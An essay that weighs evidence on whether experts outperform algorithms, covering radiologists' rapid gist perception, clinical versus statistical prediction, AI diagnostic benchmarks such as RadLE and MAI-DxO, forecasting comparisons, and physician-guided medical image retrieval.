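*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns a game by trying a few actions, checking whether the game responds as expected, and recording in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It consults these files later in the game. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, yet the system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card.

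So it's no longer generally true that people can learn from a few examples and algorithms can't, though rare diseases could still be an exception. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and a player can test a guess by making a move. But five scans of a rare tumour might include a wrong diagnosis, and nobody can experiment on the patients to find out. A specialist who knows the anatomy and has seen related tumours may well start with better assumptions than a model does, but showing this would take a medical experiment, not one with sawtooth curves.

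### Recognition in half a second

Radiologists sometimes feel that an image is abnormal before they find anything wrong with it. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an early test of this, in which experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities in X-rays they saw for a fifth of a second. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, told the radio station WBUR (2016) that many kinds of experts report the same feeling: "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad."

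Wolfe, Karla Evans and their colleagues tested this with mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. They showed radiologists each image for half a second and asked for a verdict on the woman. Half of the images contained signs of cancer. The researchers measured the radiologists' ability to tell the two kinds of image apart with a quantity called $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and Cooper, 2016) reports a $d'$ of about 1. This score measures how well radiologists distinguish abnormal images from normal ones, and is calculated as $d' = z(H) - z(F)$. $H$ is the share of abnormal images they flag, $F$ is the share of normal images they flag by mistake, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone who guesses flags both kinds equally often and gets a $d'$ of 0.

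BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016) reports that the radiologists could identify abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time. If that means they flagged 75% of the abnormal images, a $d'$ of 1 implies that they also flagged about 37% of the normal ones. Those rates would be better than chance, but no hospital could rely on the half-second impression alone. In a screening programme where 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist with those rates would catch about 4 of the 5 and call back about 370 healthy women.

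Radiologists' ability to sense an abnormality at a glance does seem to come from training. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an earlier experiment by Evans's team in which radiologists who saw a mammogram for a quarter of a second detected abnormalities at above-chance rates, while novices did not. But when the radiologists had to mark the abnormality's location on a blank outline of the breast, they did no better than chance. They also performed above chance at detection when they saw only the opposite, apparently healthy breast. Their impression therefore seems to come partly from the overall texture of the tissue and not just from a visible lump.

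Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists older mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Other radiologists had originally reported these images as normal. After a half-second look, the 23 radiologists could still tell better than chance which women would develop cancer. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, ran a similar experiment and again found results above chance, though they describe the signal as weak.

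These experiments compared radiologists with chance, so they don't show that radiologists see something an algorithm misses. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021) included an algorithm. It used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case without cancer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader gets 1.

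Fifty-three radiologists gave half-second ratings of 80 cases. Their averaged ratings had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for a neural network. A simple model that used both reached 0.88, so the radiologists' first impressions apparently contained information that the network had missed.

That is the best evidence for this kind of expertise, but it isn't very strong. Only 20 of the cases were cancers, and the plausible range for the network alone (0.63 to 0.89) overlaps a lot with the range for the combination (0.79 to 0.94). The large gain also required averaging the ratings of 53 radiologists. Adding a single radiologist's ratings instead raised the AUC by about 3% on average, and for 19 of the 53 it didn't raise the AUC at all.

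First impressions vary a lot between radiologists, which may be why averaging them helped so much. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) found that agreement between readers was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. Individual radiologists were also inconsistent when they rated the same images twice.

In a separate experiment in the 2021 paper, 19 radiologists rated 60 cases both after a half-second glance and under normal viewing conditions. Their average AUC was 0.77 after a glance and 0.90 under normal conditions. Among the cancer cases, the two ratings were almost unrelated, which Gandomkar and colleagues take as a sign that a glance and a detailed search use different information. Noise in the glance ratings would also weaken the relationship, but noise alone wouldn't explain why adding those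 ratings to the normal ones slightly improved the radiologists' performance.

Holzinger hoped that interactive learning could give algorithms the "instinctive" knowledge that doctors can't explain. But an inability to explain a judgement is mainly a problem for programmers who write rules by hand. A network that learns from labelled images needs only the doctor's judgement of each image, and can look for the pattern behind it. Software may already be able to find the pattern behind radiologists' first impressions, since *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that measurements a computer takes from the whole image can predict them. If so, developers could add those measurements to a cancer detector without involving a radiologist.

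### Facts that are missing from the data

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which a person can predict better than a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the formula, however good it is, because its inputs don't include the injury.

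Meehl didn't mean that experts should overrule formulas freely. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home, while most reasons for departing from a formula are much weaker. A doctor who overrules the formula for every other patient will probably do worse than the formula.

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether doctors are noticing relevant facts that an algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two quantities. The algorithm sees only the first and uses it precisely, while the expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be more accurate overall, even though the expert's prediction contains information about the second quantity that no algorithm could extract from the first.

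They therefore test a different hypothesis. Let $X$ be the patient's recorded features, $\hat{Y}$ the doctor's prediction, and $Y$ what actually happened. If the doctor has no useful information beyond the record, then

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which means that, among patients with the same record, the doctor's prediction is unrelated to the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose records are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
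2. Count the doctors' wrong decisions across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one that a doctor made for the other. Count the wrong decisions again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and work out how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the doctors were probably using something outside the record.

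Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor admits the first and sends the second home. The first then needs emergency treatment, and the second recovers. A doctor who had only the records would have been just as likely to make the opposite decisions, both of which would have been wrong.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The record consisted of the nine features in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted a decision to admit as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a decision to discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within 30 days.

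| Who to admit | Share of patients admitted | Patients with bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The physicians made the fewest correct decisions, partly because they were cautious. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would send home more than a quarter of those who went on to have a bad outcome, although this rule looks best in the last column. Admitting patients who scored above 1 is a fairer comparison. This simple rule avoided more unnecessary admissions than the physicians did and caught almost as many of the bad outcomes.

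The physicians nevertheless passed the test easily. In 956 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome, so swapping the decisions would not have changed the number of mistakes. The physicians were right in 42 of the other 44 pairs. If each had been a coin toss, the chance of doing that well would have been less than one in a billion.

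Alur and colleagues suggest that the physicians might have known which patients were taking blood-thinning drugs. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and the patient's electronic record may not either, but a physician can ask the patient about them. This closely resembles Meehl's broken leg example, although the test can't show that blood thinners were the explanation.

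A bigger concern is that the physicians' decisions may have influenced the outcomes. If a patient's bleeding would have stopped by itself, a specialist might still treat it in hospital, and the admission would count as correct. Sending the same patient home would also have counted as correct. Alur and colleagues point out that specialists, not the emergency physicians, chose the treatment, and that discharging a patient who returned within 30 days counted as a mistake. These safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it, so some of the 42 successes may not reflect foresight.

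The test is also hard to use in radiology. Many patients share the same nine numbers, but no two CT scans are identical, so there would be no good pairs. Alur and colleagues suggest training one model with the expert's prediction as an extra input and another without it, then comparing them on new cases. Gandomkar and colleagues did roughly this with the half-second impressions.

Knowing facts outside the data is the most durable of the expert's proposed advantages, because even a better algorithm can't recover a fact it was never given. But this knowledge is more useful when the expert helps make decisions than when the expert helps train the algorithm. If a doctor labels a patient "high risk" because of a drug that isn't in the record, the algorithm can't connect the label to anything in its data, and at best learns to treat it as noise. Recording the drug for every patient would let the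 algorithm learn from it, and would also remove that part of the doctor's advantage.

### Shortcuts through a huge search

Some problems have too many possible answers to check. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links in the chain could take only three positions, there would be $3^{100}$ possible shapes, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Holzinger argued that an expert can shrink such a search by picking out promising candidates, so that an otherwise NP-hard problem "reduces greatly in complexity".

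Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

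The definition covers every possible input, including the worst one. Someone who spots the right fold for one protein has solved a single input, and the problem as a whole is as hard as before. An expert who correctly fixed half of the 100 links would leave far fewer shapes, $3^{50}$ or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, but the number remaining would still grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

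If an expert could make any input easy by answering ten yes-or-no questions, a computer could do without the expert by trying all 1,024 possible sets of answers and keeping the best result. To make a difference in the worst case, the expert would have to supply far more information than ten answers, and nobody has shown that experts have it.

But scientists rarely need to solve the worst case. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are a very unusual sample of all possible chains, and good guesses may work well on them. Holzinger's Foldit example makes more sense as evidence for this weaker claim.

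In the computer game Foldit, players pull and twist a protein, and their score rises as the estimated energy of its shape falls. The software makes small adjustments automatically, while the players decide which large changes to try, including ones that lower the score at first. In 2011, Khatib and colleagues reported that players had modelled an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for scientists to work out its structure, after other methods had failed for more than a decade. Most players had little or no training in biochemistry, though, so their success is evidence for human problem-solving in general more than for expertise.

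DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 removed most of this advantage in 2020. In that year's CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published, it achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and scores of around 90 are roughly comparable with laboratory measurements. AlphaFold compares a protein with its relatives in other species rather than trying possible shapes one by one. Two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded shape, and AlphaFold combines this evidence with patterns learned from known structures.

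AlphaFold makes very good predictions for proteins that occur in nature, though it does less well on those with few known relatives. Like Foldit, it did not make the underlying NP-hard problem easy. It also relied heavily on human experts, who spent decades determining the roughly 170,000 structures that DeepMind used to train it, but they did that work before the training, not interactively.

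## Direct comparisons of experts and algorithms

Experts with knowledge that an algorithm lacks can still make worse predictions than the algorithm, because they may give that knowledge too much weight or apply it inconsistently. Researchers have to test both on the same cases to find out which predicts better.

### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before modern machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one study.

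*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviews 136 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in their head, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. The rule was clearly more accurate in just under half of the studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in only 8 (6%), and the rest were roughly ties. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate, and the clinicians' experience made little difference.

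In most of the eight studies where clinicians outperformed the formula, they had more information than it did, like the person in Meehl's example who knows about the broken leg. But extra information didn't reliably help. Clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the evidence included an interview.

Formulas have the advantage of consistency. Suppose a clinician judges the same cases on two different days, and the two sets of judgements have a correlation of $\rho$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If the clinician's average judgement over many days would have a correlation of $r$ with the outcome, then the correlation for a single day's judgement is

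$$r_{\text{single}} = r\sqrt{\rho}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.64$, the correlation is only 0.4. A formula that applied the clinician's reasoning consistently would reach 0.5. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found this effect in 1970, when he fitted a formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians diagnosing patients from a personality test. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician whose judgements it was fitted to.

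The exact weights in a formula also matter less than one might expect. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas giving every factor equal weight often predicted better than experts, whose skill lay mainly in choosing the factors. If several factors point towards the same outcome, giving one slightly too much weight rarely changes which patient ranks higher.

This record is less informative about radiology, where experts have to read X-rays, which no formula in the 1950s could do. In most of these studies, somebody had already turned the evidence into numbers, such as test scores or symptom ratings, before the expert or the formula combined it. The results are therefore good evidence that people combine information badly, but not that they perceive it badly.

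### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists and trainees with general-purpose AI models that can look at images directly. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 X-ray, CT and MRI images from difficult cases collected from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models had to name the single most specific diagnosis for each image, without the patient's history. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

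In September 2025, the radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-5 scored 25% at the lowest reasoning effort setting and only 26% at the highest, which took six times as long.

Many of the models' mistakes were failures to detect what was in the image. In one case, GPT-5 missed a swelling at the lower end of the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder, and reported cysts in normal kidneys. In another, it correctly described signs of over-inflated lungs but then called the X-ray normal.

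Two months later, the same team tested Google's new model on the same images, which they had kept private. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. It also recognised a case of appendicitis that earlier models had missed.

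It is less clear whether Gemini 3 Pro surpassed the trainees, because the original paper's figures for them are inconsistent. The paper reports their overall accuracy as 45%, but its separate figures of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays would make it about 56%. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees. The radiologists scored far higher either way.

The team released a larger version, RadLE 2.0, in July 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, nearly matched the radiologists on the share of correct diagnoses. But on the main score, which accounts for confidence, the radiologists got 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758.

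On this score, each case is worth up to 10 points. The reader names a diagnosis and rates their confidence from 0 to 4, or says "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the reader has a probability $p$ of being right, a fully confident answer is therefore worth on average

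$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

points. This is negative if $p$ is below 50%. On an ordinary accuracy score, by contrast, a guess costs nothing, so a model should always guess.

Two imaginary readers who are equally accurate can therefore get very different scores. Suppose both answer with full confidence whenever they answer at all:

| Reader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
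| Always answers | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 |
| Declines many hard cases | 110 | 30 | 60 | 55% | 800 |

The gap between the radiologists and the models in July came largely from models answering cases they should have declined. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Models trained specifically for medicine were among the worst in this respect, as they attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. The size of the gap also depends on the penalty for mistakes. Datta's team subtracted as many points for a confident mistake as it awarded for a confident correct answer. A hospital might consider the mistake much worse, and a larger penalty would lower the models' scores further.

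Radiologists also scored less than half of the available points, and people who read X-rays can be overconfident too. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in which professionals were right on only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident. So the radiologists' advantage on RadLE 2.0 is that they judged their own reliability better than the models did, which doesn't mean they judged it well.

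The July results don't cover the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The best score on the original 50 cases rose by more than 20 points in about three months, so the remaining gap could close quickly, especially if developers train models to decline when they are unsure.

### How the choice of cases tilts the result

Suppose an expert and an algorithm each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. Both get 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 810 patients and both wrong on 10. On another 90 only the expert is right, and on the last 90 only the algorithm is. Although neither is better, a researcher could make either one look better by choosing which cases to include:

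| Cases in the test | Expert's accuracy | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 900 that the expert got right | 100% | 90% |
| The 100 that the expert got wrong | 0% | 90% |
| The 180 on which exactly one was right | 50% | 50% |

RadLE's case selection probably favoured radiologists. Two radiologists chose the original 50 cases, and they included a case only if the image was enough to determine a single, unambiguous diagnosis. This would have excluded images that look ambiguous to radiologists but from which a model could recognise the disease. Radiologists share much of their training, so images that two of them find unambiguous are likely to be clear to others as well.

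Datta and colleagues also left routine cases out of the test because they wanted to find the models' limits, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to ordinary practice. They cite another study in which OpenAI's older o1 model scored 59% on a radiology society's "Case of the Day" questions, statistically comparable to expert radiologists. Those questions were in exam format, which is easier for a model than producing a diagnosis from scratch.

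### Diagnosis from written records

AI has done better in comparisons where much of the evidence is text. Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. A study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested it on complicated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using the journal's published diagnoses as the reference standard.

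The software and the physicians each started with a short summary of the patient. They then had to request more details from a separate language model, which had the full case but gave only what they asked for. This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because asking for the wrong test doesn't provide the information needed for the diagnosis.

凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was 83% accurate, compared with 36% for general practitioners and general internists who could consult reference materials. MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47% on more typical emergency cases, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

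Physicians' access to reference materials seems to affect these comparisons a lot. In June 2025, King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Those physicians worked without textbooks, colleagues or search engines. In the 2026 study, which allowed reference materials, the software's rate was only a little over twice that of the physicians, even though its own accuracy had hardly changed. The reference materials may not explain the whole difference, because the physicians and the exact cases may also have differed.

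The choice of cases also favoured the software. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusually instructive, and in a real hospital such patients would normally see one or more specialists. As 凤凰网 points out, Microsoft didn't include specialists in the comparison. A general practitioner who fails to recognise a rare blood disorder may still do the right thing by referring the patient to a haematologist, but this test counts that as a failure. The journal also publishes the answers, so some of them might have been in a model's training data.

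The result is strong evidence that software can beat general physicians at naming rare diseases, but not that it can beat the specialists who treat them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't show what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

Another 2026 study in *Science* compared a language model with physicians on real emergency department cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's o1, already old by then. In the early stages of care, o1 named the correct diagnosis or something very close in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians, according to an excerpt from *Science* in Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*.

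The comparison used only text. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* reports the researchers' warning that clinicians must also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The model's input includes a patient's grey skin and sweating only if somebody wrote them down.

### Ward diagnoses in Johannesburg

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared the diagnoses of ten AI models with those that doctors made during actual care at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The study used the records of 539 patients. For 300 of them, panels of two senior specialists reviewed the record and agreed on a diagnosis, which became the reference standard.

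The study needed over 10,000 evaluations, too many for the specialists, so three language models scored every diagnosis against the panel's on a scale from 1 to 5. These AI judges gave scores about a point lower than the specialists did. On diagnostic accuracy alone, the hospital's doctors averaged 2.72, the weakest AI model 2.91, and the best, GPT-5.1, 3.36. The judges rated about 22% of the hospital's diagnoses as carrying a serious risk to the patient, compared with 10% to 18% for the AI models.

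Bassett and colleagues chose 139 of the 300 cases roughly at random, with some balancing between types of disease. They chose the other 161 because the AI models and the hospital's doctors disagreed most about them. The models and doctors both scored worse on these cases, but the doctors' scores dropped more than those of nearly all the models, evidently because the panels sided with the models more often. The models also beat the hospital's diagnoses on the random cases, so the selection of disputed cases doesn't explain their lead.

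A larger problem is that the two sides worked under different conditions. The hospital's doctors were busy and often had incomplete information, while the models received the assembled record afterwards. That record included the doctors' notes on the patient's symptoms and examination and the radiologists' written reports on the scans, so the models had help from the doctors they were being compared with.

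Some of the models' apparent skill at diagnosis came from the radiologists' reading of the scans, as an accident showed. The researchers first gave the models images of the radiologists' reports that were too small to read, then discovered the mistake and reran the models with readable versions. The average score rose by about 6%, even though the models had received the scans themselves both times. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, with its overall score rising from 2.90 to 3.28.

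The specialist panels that set the reference standard could also be wrong. The researchers picked the 20 cases on which the panels and the models disagreed most and asked the most senior specialists to decide. Against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels, though the advantage was statistically convincing only for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The senior specialists had seen the panels' and the models' answers, which may have influenced them, and 20 cases is few. But if the original panels were often wrong about the hardest cases, the main results understate how well the models did.

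### Prostate scans

Prostate MRI allows a comparison between radiologists and software built for one task. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes an international study of PI-CAI-2B, a system trained on 18,471 scans. The researchers tested it on three separate groups of men, one of 476 with suspected cancer and two of 1,108 and 390 from screening programmes. These groups are much closer to a hospital's normal workload than a collection of puzzling cases would be.

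The system's AUC was 0.86 for the men with suspected cancer, 0.89 in the larger screening group and 0.84 in the smaller one. Its results agreed with the diagnoses from standard care in 83% of the men with suspected cancer, compared with 67.4% for radiologists working without AI. In the smaller screening group, agreement was 87.7% for the system and 72.8% for the radiologists.

Despite these differences, the researchers cautiously called the system's performance "comparable" to the radiologists', and their more detailed results support that caution. In the larger screening group, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms, the system found over 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but led to more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller group, it detected about as many significant cancers as the radiologists, with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies.

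Whether experts or algorithms perform better depends on how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one extra cancer found, and health systems could reasonably disagree about that.

A biopsy result is also a more independent reference standard than a panel of radiologists, but it is incomplete because men usually have a biopsy after something looked suspicious. If only the AI flags a tumour and nobody takes a sample, researchers may never learn that the AI was right.

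### Forecasts and research tasks

Forecasting avoids most of these problems, because forecasts are checked against what happens. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks people and AI systems, or "bots", to estimate the probability of future events, such as the result of an election. Nobody can choose questions that one side is known to get right, and the answers cannot have been in any model's training data.

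Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the similarly close spring 2026 comparison, they had led by 20 points. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

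$$\text{lead} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{professionals}}}{p_{\text{bots}}}$$

A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. If Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on the same questions, some would have been chosen through luck, and the result would slightly overstate the bots' skill. Even so, professional forecasters have lost nearly all of a large advantage within about a year.

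Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found a much larger gap on tasks from its own research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave the tasks to six recent models and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

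The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings were important. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves wouldn't have solved these problems. They did better on a more clearly defined task, the analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor.

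Epoch chose the tasks and set the standard, so a model with a different but equally good approach to research might have lost points. Epoch also compared the models with what it expects from staff rather than with staff doing the tasks under the same conditions, and an employee might sometimes miss that standard too.

### Tasks on which experts still lead

Experts beat algorithms most clearly on RadLE and Epoch's research tasks. In both tests, people from the experts' own profession chose the tasks and decided what counted as a good answer. When real events determined the right answer, as in forecasting, experts and algorithms tied. This may be because experts favour answers that resemble their own. The South African study is evidence against this explanation, since the specialists there agreed with the AI models more often than with the hospital's doctors.

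A better explanation may be that some work is hard to check without expertise, which also makes it hard to train an algorithm to do. A developer can automatically reward a model for a correct forecast or a diagnosis that matches the biopsy, but rewarding it for noticing which of ten findings deserves a reader's attention requires an expert or a rubric that captures the expert's judgement.

Experts also do better than algorithms when a task rewards recognising that they don't know the answer. This accounted for most of the radiologists' lead on RadLE 2.0, and it matters in practice because an unsure radiologist can order another scan or ask a colleague. The advantage may not last, though. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best model at handing over difficult cases, and The Decoder reports that Meta had recently cut the model's rate of false answers nearly in half by making it decline more often.

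The results also depend on how specialised the experts are. Board-certified radiologists did far better than trainees on difficult images, and MAI-DxO beat general physicians on diseases they rarely see. A comparison between doctors and an algorithm can therefore favour either side, depending on which doctors take part.

These comparisons also barely test how well experts gather evidence. Somebody had already examined the emergency patients, written the notes in Johannesburg and taken the prostate scans. MAI-DxO chose its own questions, but a language model that had the complete case answered them in clear text. A real patient may be confused, or forget to mention a blood-thinning drug unless the doctor asks about it twice. Experts may well have a large advantage in gathering evidence, but a fair test would have to let the algorithm question the patient too.

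## Image search in radiology guided by the radiologist's judgements

A radiologist who can't identify a disease can look for earlier patients with similar scans and check what disease they had. These patients are hard to find in archives that can hold millions of examinations. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind the gap* that hospital search tools rely on keywords from written reports, which are often incomplete. Content-based image retrieval searches the pixels instead. The radiologist submits an image, called the query, and the software returns the archived images that resemble it most.

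In this task, the software compares the query with more images than any person could look through, and the radiologist judges which results are relevant.

The radiologist's judgement is necessary because, according to *Dual-Force ISOMAP*, medical images that look alike often have different meanings, and images with the same meaning can look different. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an example found while building a search tool for pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope. When the researchers set the tool to find as many fused glands as possible, which help to grade prostate cancer, some of the results showed harmless connective tissue because small dots in it resembled tightly fused glands.

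A computer measures brightness, texture and shape, while a radiologist thinks in terms such as "spiculated mass", a lump with spiky edges that may be cancer. Researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

### ASSERT: searching from an outlined region

In the late 1990s, engineers at Purdue University worked with radiologists to build ASSERT, a system that narrowed the gap by having a physician point to the disease. *Content-Based Retrieval from Medical Image Databases* (Brodley, Kak and colleagues, 1999) describes how it worked on CT scans of the lungs.

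The physician first draws around the diseased region, which takes a few seconds. Without the outline, measurements would mostly describe healthy tissue. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, a nodule 20 pixels across covers about 0.1% of the area, so it barely affects the average brightness. Software of the time couldn't draw the outline, because many lung diseases fade into the surrounding tissue without a clear edge. The physician also marks the fissures between the lobes and other landmarks, since the position of an abnormality is a clue to its cause.

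The software then computes 125 features. Some describe the region's shape, brightness and edges. Some describe its texture, based on how often pixels of one brightness lie near pixels of another. Others compare the region with the rest of the lung or measure its distance from the lung's boundary. Most features are useless for any given search, so an algorithm picks a small set by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that improves accuracy most.

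Next, the system predicts which disease the region shows. It then searches archived images of that disease, using a different set of features chosen for that disease. Brodley and colleagues justify the switch by pointing out that the features that distinguish cats from dogs aren't the ones that distinguish a collie from an Australian sheepdog. Similarly, a feature that separates emphysema from other diseases may not separate mild emphysema from severe. Nobody had labelled such subtypes, so the algorithm grouped the images of each disease using various sets of features and kept the set that produced the most compact and distinct groups. The system then shows the physician the four nearest images.

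The archive contained 312 images from 62 patients, with 518 outlined regions. In the first test, the researchers used each region as a query, excluded all images of the same patient, and counted how many of the four nearest results had the same diagnosis. This test used a single set of features for all diseases. With features based on the outlined region, 72% of results matched, compared with 51% for features of the whole lung.

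One disease, centrilobular emphysema, accounted for 314 of the 518 regions, so results drawn at random would have matched about 40% of the time. Whole-lung features did about 11 points better than chance, and outlined regions about 32 points better.

The test shows that it helps to know where the disease is, but not that only a doctor can supply this information. In his thesis on ASSERT, *A physician-in-the-loop content-based image retrieval system for medical image databases*, Shyu says that automatic methods could not extract these regions. Some now can. Shan and colleagues, for example, trained a network to outline infected lung tissue, although it learned from radiologists' outlines.

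The second test examined the disease-specific features. A lung specialist on the team rated the results of 27 queries without knowing which method had found each image. The specialist accepted 98 of the 108 images (90.74%) that ASSERT found with disease-specific features, compared with 42 of the 108 (38.89%) found by an ordinary search that used one set of features for the whole archive.

This comparison gave ASSERT an advantage because the researchers assumed that it always predicted the right disease. It therefore searched only images with the correct diagnosis, while the ordinary search had to find the right disease by itself. In a separate test, the prediction was right 93.33% of the time. Even if every wrong prediction had produced four useless images, ASSERT would still have scored about 85%.

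The 93% may be too high. Brodley and colleagues excluded a patient's other images from the search tests, but they don't describe doing so when they tested disease prediction, so some correct predictions may have come from another image of the same patient. They also warn that accuracy can be far lower for diseases with few images in the archive, which are probably the diseases a doctor most needs help with.

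Two thirds of the queries showed centrilobular emphysema, and for these the specialist accepted 71 of ASSERT's 72 images. For the other nine queries, the specialist accepted 27 of 36, compared with 5 of 36 from the ordinary search. So ASSERT's advantage wasn't limited to emphysema, but the evidence for other diseases comes from nine queries and one person's opinion. In the only query showing sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the specialist strongly rejected all four images as comparisons, even though they came from patients with sarcoidosis.

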